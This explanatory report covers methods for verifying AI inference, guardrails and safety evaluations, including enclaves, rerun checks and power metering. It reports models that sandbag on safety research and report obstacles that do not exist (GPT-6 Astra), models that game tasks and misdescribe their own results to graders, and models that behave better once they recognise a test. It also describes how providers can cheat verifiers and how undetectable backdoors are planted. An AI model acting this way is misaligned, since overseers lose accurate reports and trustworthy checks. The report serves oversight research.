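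The cause is the order-dependent rounding that also complicates floating-point proofs. The order depends on the number of requests in a batch, the type of GPU, the number of GPUs that share the model, and the software version. In a mixture of experts, other users' requests can also affect which experts process a token. Specially written software can remove these differences on fixed hardware, but providers use many kinds of hardware, so the verifier needs a tolerance.

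Like Sable's prover, the verifier can run the finished text through the model in a single pass, which often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. The pass shows which token the model would have produced next at each position, so one early difference does not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) sets its tolerance on values inside the network. Changing the order of additions barely affects large values but can make small ones cancel to exactly zero, so the provider records the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer for every 32 tokens. Listing each value with its position would take 768 bytes, but a polynomial through all 128 points takes 258. The verifier recomputes the values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. It accepts up to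 38 mismatches, with further limits on differences in the remaining digits.

Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software produced at most 28 mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and swapping the model produced at least 125. Recording takes 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a check takes 81 milliseconds.

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose its limits after studying the same error figures, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on other models and hardware. They expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold does not work for changes as small as quantization.

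A dishonest provider can also generate a reply with a cheaper model, run that reply once through the audited model and record the internal values from that pass. Every value will be correct, even though the audited model did not generate the reply. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which affects any method that checks only the network's internal values.

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, closes the gap by checking the choice of words. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so they draw the same random number $g_i$ for each candidate token. The software adds this number, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the model's score $\ell_i$ and picks the token with the highest total:

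$$t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i).$$

Suppose the verifier's own top choice has a total of 7.31 and the token the provider sent has 7.29. Rounding could easily explain that gap of 0.02, but a gap of 2.2 would be suspicious. In tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

To set the tolerance, Karvonen and colleagues generated about a million tokens with each of several honest setups, which used different GPUs or divided the model differently. They measured how well the average gap separates honest batches from altered ones while allowing false alarms on at most 1 percent of honest batches. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. It needs fewer tokens but cannot check the choice of words. The cache in the table is the model's stored record of the text so far.

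| Change to the service | Tokens needed by Token-DiFR | Tokens needed by Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | About 300 | 2–4 |
| Cache cut to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | About 4; up to 20 for the hardest model |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | Cannot detect |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand; unreliable for one model on mixed hardware | Cannot detect |

These figures depend on what the verifier accepts as honest. For one of the three models, a widely used software package differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. A verifier that counted this package as honest use would accuse fewer honest providers but miss the 8-bit cache more often.

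Rerunning 5,000 tokens costs a few cents at typical prices. Developers can also use the method to look for accidental errors in their own services. For example, Anthropic once served a model for weeks with a bug that often prevented it from choosing the most likely token, so it sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters.

Outsiders can already use Token-DiFR on open models without a shared seed by requesting answers at temperature zero, which removes randomness from sampling. But a dishonest provider could serve the right model only for those requests. For outsiders to check ordinary traffic, the provider has to let customers set the seed and has to disclose how its software uses it. With a closed model, only the developer, or someone it trusts with the weights, can run the check.

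### How many answers to check

Suppose 1 percent of a service's answers come from another model and the check never makes a mistake. The chance that 300 random checks all miss is $0.99^{300}$, so they find at least one substituted answer with probability

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx0.95.$$

This holds whether the service gives ten thousand answers a day or a hundred million. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to $1/q$, whereas the number of replies needed for model equality testing grows with $1/q^2$.

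In practice, a check will wrongly flag some honest answers. If it flags 1 percent of them, 300 checks of an honest provider have a 95 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. A verifier therefore cannot treat a single alarm as proof of cheating. It could rerun the flagged answers on several machines, or count only gaps much larger than any it saw in honest runs.

Small changes are hard to detect from a single answer. Token-DiFR needs 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit cache, more than most answers contain. The verifier can combine many answers, but if only 1 percent of them came from the altered service, the other 99 percent will hide the difference.

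As with other random checks, the provider must commit to its answers before any are selected for checking, for instance by publishing a hash of each answer together with its request and seed. Otherwise it could rerun the selected requests on the audited model and hand over those answers instead.

### Keeping the weights secret during a rerun

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the check inside an enclave on the provider's side, so that the client never receives the weights. Its system, AFTUNE, covers fine-tuning as well as inference. The client supplies the training data and settings, and wants to know whether the provider used them and then served the resulting model.

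AFTUNE runs the main computation on ordinary GPUs and divides it into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers and, for training, a few consecutive steps. The provider stores the values that pass between blocks and sends the client their hashes. Later, the client picks a block at random. An enclave loads that block's weights and stored values, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results within a tolerance for rounding. The client learns only whether the block passed. Because the enclave loads one block at a time, it can run on an ordinary processor and check a model far too large to fit in its memory.

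Suppose a model's 80 layers are divided into 20 blocks of four, and each check covers one randomly chosen block. If the provider substituted a different model throughout, no block's weights would match the published hashes, so a single check would detect the substitution. If the provider altered the calculation in just one block, a single check would have a 1 in 20 chance of detecting the change.

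Jin and colleagues describe the overhead as modest. Their design assumes that the enclave is secure, even though the provider being checked runs the machine. A provider that extracted the enclave's signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could forge a passing result.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, describes a system that doesn't rely on any chip both sides must trust. Cankaya designed it for rival states that might attack each other's equipment. Network taps copy the traffic between the prover's AI servers and give the verifier only signed hashes, while the prover keeps the readable records. The verifier later chooses a random sample, and the prover loads those records into a facility with no outside connection. Computers there rerun the work and release only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on, such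 as whether an approved model produced the output.

In Cankaya's proposed system, the weights would stay inside the monitored site, and no confidential data would leave, even in encrypted form. Several simple devices from different supply chains would calculate each hash and check one another. Guards and cameras would watch the equipment, and sensors would detect radio or acoustic signals that might leak secrets. The targets are for the system to work with existing AI hardware, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. The system does not yet exist, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts could find its mistakes.

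Cankaya relies on deterrence more than on perfect detection. A state that wants to cheat in secret will hold back if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. But faulty software or a random hardware error could also cause a mismatch. Deterrence weakens if cheats can blame every mismatch on such faults, and the agreement will collapse if verifiers treat every one as cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, and asks readers how the procedure should work.

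### Work that nobody declared

Rerunning a sample shows that the provider did the recorded work correctly, but not that the records are complete. A developer could pass every check on its public service while staff use an unaudited version or another copy serves a favoured customer from a different building. Network taps make this harder because they record undeclared traffic too, but they cover only the cables they are connected to. *Beyond Training* rates none of its 20 mechanisms for governing models in use as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

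Hidden work still consumes electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an operator could hide from an inspector who reads a meter on the power supply. Their result, $\beta$, is the largest amount of hidden work consistent with the meter readings, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period using its declared number format.

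An operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the numbers, their format, where they sit in memory and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheat runs its declared work as efficiently as possible, then spends the saved energy on hidden work. Leaving out overheads such as cooling, the limit is

$$\beta=\min\left(h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}},\;\gamma(1-h)\right).$$

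Here $h$ is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy a declared operation uses. $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation uses, and $\gamma$ is how many times faster the machine runs in the hidden work's number format. The second term is there because hidden work must also fit into the time left over.

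For example, suppose declared work uses half the machine, each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden one can use as little as 0.5. The energy term is $0.5\times0.4/0.5=0.4$. If hidden operations run twice as fast, the time term is $2\times0.5=1$. The smaller value applies, so the operator could hide work equal to up to 40 percent of the machine's capacity.

On Nvidia A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues found $\beta=1.16$ in the worst case. This exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. The figure is an upper limit that assumes every quantity takes the value most favorable to the cheat at once, which may be impossible in practice. However, a schedule they designed to match the expected energy use still reached a $\beta$ of at least 0.41. With the tightest restrictions they considered, the limit fell to 0.059. The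 verifier can tighten the limit by rerunning the declared work under the observed conditions, which narrows the range of energy use consistent with honest reporting.

The calculation assumes a perfect meter that the operator cannot tamper with. It also assumes that the declared work took place. A meter cannot confirm this because it measures only the amount of computation, not the kind, so recomputation or some other check is needed. The meter also does not cover machines on another power supply.

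If the lowest limit applied to a data centre with 10,000 H100s, an operator could still hide as much computation as 590 of them can perform. That would be enough to run about 45 secret copies of a trillion-parameter model, at 13 H100s per 8-bit copy. One copy would use only 0.13 percent of the data centre's capacity.

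## Proof-of-Guardrail and the step from a verified run to a safety claim

Outsiders can also check a safeguard placed around a model. Many companies offer agents, programs in which a language model plans and calls tools. They say that a guardrail filters unsafe requests and replies, but a user cannot tell from the replies whether it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the agent and its guardrail in an enclave, so that a reply can come with a signed statement that the guardrail ran.

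### A signed statement that the filter ran

The filter must be open source. A public wrapper program contains it, and all messages and tool calls pass through the wrapper. The chip hashes the wrapper and filter when the enclave starts, and the developer then loads the agent, whose instructions stay secret. For a message $x$ and a reply $r$, the chip signs the hash of the public code together with

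$$d=\text{Hash}(x,r).$$

The user checks the signature and both hashes. To test this check, Jin and colleagues modified the filter in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the reply in another 100. The check detected every change.

Since the signed hash leaves out the agent, the developer can change the agent without a new audit, but the user learns nothing about the agent or the model behind it. In the experiments, the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the model that checked whether messages were safe, Llama Guard 3, both ran outside the enclave. The signed statement therefore showed that the public program had called an outside service for Llama Guard's result. The user still had to trust that service to run the right model.

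Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and also ran it as a Telegram bot. They measured the delay with Llama Guard and Loki, a tool that checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Reply to a chat message | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
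| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Reply to a factual question | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Signing adds a tenth of a second. Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34 percent, which matches the two chat measurements, but the average of all four measurements is 30 percent. The enclave machine costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that would otherwise be enough, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory.

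The filters make many mistakes. Llama Guard caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. If an agent produced 50 unsafe replies and the filter did equally well on them, 23 would reach users with a valid signature. A dishonest developer can get more unsafe replies past the filter by testing different wording on its own copy, since the filter is public. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a genuine proof. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the filter, so they suggest letting developers load only text instructions. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

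### From a verified run to a claim about behaviour

The same gap appears when a developer moves from any verified test to a general claim, such as "this deployed model will not deceive its operators". The argument for that claim has four premises:

1. An evaluator tested these weights.
2. The test ran as stated and found no deception.
3. The same system is deployed.
4. Behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use.

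Therefore the deployed model will not deceive its operators.

The first three premises are about past computations, so commitments, enclaves, proofs and trusted reruns can support them if these methods also cover the system's instructions and settings. The fourth premise is about future conversations, so no signature or proof about the test can support it. Even if it holds, a finite test with no failures supports the claim that the system rarely deceives but doesn't show that it never will.

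The developer also has to define deception before anyone can test for it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard that is. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI researchers noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitoring software did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. OpenAI then built a test in which the model met about 10 percent of the hidden grading criteria when a coding task was presented as safety research, and about 16 percent when a matched task was presented as capabilities work.

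An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of strategy, and suggested that the model might find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly. If deception requires intent, these false reports may not count as deception, although they did mislead the operators. The researchers noticed the problem in their work before they wrote the test, which also matters for the fourth premise.

### Models that recognise a test

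Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the best-documented reason to doubt that behaviour in tests carries over to use outside them. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions. The rate of such actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. The models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the paper on this work, attributes part of the improvement to the models' greater awareness of their situation.

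Counting how often a model mentions a test probably underestimates how often it recognises one, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured recognition directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models compared from each of three companies, the newest scored highest. The scores depend somewhat on the material, since models found conversations written by Claude more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini.

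Developers have also started looking for signs of evaluation awareness inside their models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge then scored whether treating the situation as a test had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these results from the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), states that the model showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

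| Model | What the evaluators counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Mentions of a test, before and after training against covert actions | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini (2025) | The same | 0.9% → 5.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Runs of a scheming test with reasoning about evaluation | Up to one third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Mentions of a test, from early to late in training | 20% → 80% |
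| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Audit records in which awareness shaped a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | The same | 43% |

The rates come from different tests and methods, so they are comparable only within a series. cheema also complains that Anthropic's card includes almost nothing about the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how to adjust the safety results.

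A simple model shows why the size matters. Suppose a model never deceives when it recognises a test and deceives at a rate $d$ otherwise. If it recognises a share $a$ of the test cases, the evaluator will measure

$$d_{\text{test}}=(1-a)\,d.$$

With $a=0.8$, a measured rate of 0.1 percent means a rate of 0.5 percent in use, provided the model does not mistake real use for a test. If the model recognises every test case, the measured rate is zero whatever $d$ is.

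In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. In other tasks, peralice first dismissed some of the grader's accusations as mistakes, then found that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. A test for deception can therefore also fail because the model deceives the person grading it.

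Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones.

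The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain more than awareness of being tested alone. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

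Other studies found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1 percent, and another in which mentioning a test had little influence on behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, in the Codex comparison, models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. That correlation is a good reason to keep using such tests to compare models, but it does not establish the developer's fourth premise, because a model that deceives less often than its predecessor may still deceive.

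### Planted behaviour that testing cannot find

The models in these studies presumably learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A dishonest developer could deliberately plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are infeasible to detect if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

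In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company hides a check for a digital signature in the model. Anyone with the secret key can change a few unimportant digits of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the application carries a valid signature and the model approves it. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's is as hard as forging a signature. The construction works for any classifier, and it survives further training by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights.

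An auditor who only sends prompts would be no more likely to detect a backdoor of this kind in a language model. The model could give its operators honest answers in millions of test conversations and deceptive ones when a message carried the right signature. The auditor's score would be accurate, and every premise except the fourth would be true.

Inspecting the weights does not always help either. For two simple types of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other on random neural networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The first construction assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. The second assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph. Neither proof covers the way companies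 train large language models, so similar backdoors may be possible in those models, but the result is not evidence that any current model has one.

These white-box constructions also affect proofs of training. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the starting values. A proof that every update was correct would miss this unless it also showed where the random numbers came from. Choi and colleagues' rule, which derives the starting weights from a hash of the data, would remove most of the trainer's freedom to choose them. Goldwasser and colleagues add that verified training mainly helps a client who chooses the algorithm and buys only computing power. The case of a leading AI developer is harder because the developer designs the training itself.

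*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on how well a poisoning-based backdoor can be hidden. If the trigger can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can then run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

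This helps an honest developer whose data an outsider has poisoned and who can collect examples of the trigger after an incident. It gives an auditor much less protection against the developer. An auditor usually has no examples of the trigger before release, and Kaneko's result does not cover a developer who writes a secret directly into the weights or rigs the random numbers.

### Tests that the developer does not publish

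A developer can mislead the public without any backdoor by choosing which results to release. Suppose a model deceives its operators in 2 percent of test situations, and each test consists of 100 such situations drawn independently. The chance of a test with no deception is

$$0.98^{100}\approx0.13.$$

If the developer runs 20 such tests, the chance that at least one finds no deception is $1-(1-0.13)^{20}$, or about 94 percent. The developer can then publish that result with a valid proof, which contains no information about the other 19 tests.

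Choosing among models has the same effect, as with the 27 private variants that Trask and colleagues mention. An auditor can reduce the problem by fixing the number of tests and the passing score in advance, and by having the enclave record each test in a public log before it starts, so that a missing result would be visible. But a developer that has the test items can first run them on its own machines without logging them, and agree to an official run only once it knows the model will pass.

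### Secret questions and internal probes

Secret test items prevent this rehearsal, and enclaves are the most practical way to keep them secret from the developer. In the trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the evaluators used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed, so Google could not train the model on them or select a variant that did well on them. This makes the fourth premise more plausible, because good behaviour on unseen questions is less likely to result from preparation.

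A secret test can lose its value even if it never leaks, because a model can recognise the style of a test question it has never seen. OpenAI lists inconsistent tool results, artificial data and suspiciously convenient obstacles among the clues, and warns that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Evaluators could learn more by examining a model's activations, the internal values it computes. Trask and colleagues note that evaluators often ask for the weights to do this. Li and colleagues cite work in which a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detected evaluation awareness in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In other studies they cite, weakening or strengthening the internal signals associated with this awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

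An auditor could use this method to test the fourth premise directly. Let $h$ be the list of activations at some layer and $v$ a direction of length 1 that represents "this is a test". The auditor removes that direction by computing

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, then $h'=(0,4)$. The auditor runs the deception test once with $h$ and once with $h'$. If the deception rate rises from 1 to 8 percent, the first result probably depended on the model recognising the test. A control run with a random direction in place of $v$ would show whether the change came merely from disturbing the model.

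Inside an enclave, the auditor could do all this without taking a copy of the weights, and the enclave would release only the rates. But the Gemini trial used only prompts, and probing needs closer cooperation. Finding a good direction takes exploratory work, which is difficult when the safest audit designs release only a single number at the end. The auditor's program must also connect to the developer's software for running the model, and in the trial the evaluators could not inspect the proprietary parts of Google's software. An apparently unchanged deception rate would be only modest evidence, because the auditor may have removed the wrong direction or only part of the signal.

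### An auditor in a box

Petrie and colleagues expect that every worrying capability will be hard to list in advance, and a fixed test covers only what its designers thought of. An "auditor in a box", which researchers proposed and prototyped in 2026, is more flexible. It is an open language model in an enclave that reads confidential material and answers questions about it. The two sides first sign a plan that fixes the inputs, prompts, any other code and the form of the output. The model cannot change the plan, but it can interpret documents or conversations whose contents nobody could have anticipated.

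One proposed use would let a developer monitor customers for misuse without being able to read everything they write. The developer stores conversations encrypted with a key that only the enclave holds. It can then submit questions, such as whether an account shows signs of work on a biological weapon, and the enclave rejects any outside the agreed scope. The output can be as short as yes or no. Customers lose the promise that nobody keeps their data, but they can verify the limit on what the developer can look for.

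The other use is a recurring outside audit. An evaluator spends time inside a company, works out which questions matter, such as whether the company trains its models on their written reasoning, and turns each into an automatic check. The enclave might then release one bit a week. This can confirm that the agreed check ran, but not that the company did nothing elsewhere, so the evaluator has to return regularly to confirm that the check is still connected to the company's real systems.

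The designers describe three problems that better chips would not solve. First, the two sides have to agree on the exact wording of the prompts, and each needs to understand how the model will apply them to data it has not seen. Second, the auditing model will raise false alarms. The designers suggest letting the accused party submit evidence that clears it, and recording failed appeals in a public log so that nobody can secretly keep appealing until one succeeds. Third, the accused party can practise on its own copy of the open model and hide instructions in its data that make the auditor overlook a problem. Choosing the auditor at random from several models would make this harder. In the prototype, anyone can log in as both parties and see each side's data, and no determined opponent has tried to break it.

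To check the claim about deception, such an auditor could read a random sample of real sessions and count false reports to operators. This would rely less on the fourth premise, because it measures behaviour in use. The auditor would still have to recognise the false reports, and OpenAI's own monitors failed to flag GPT-6 Astra's as misaligned. A sample of past sessions could also miss a rare trigger. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies, which relies on people to notice what a signed plan leaves out.
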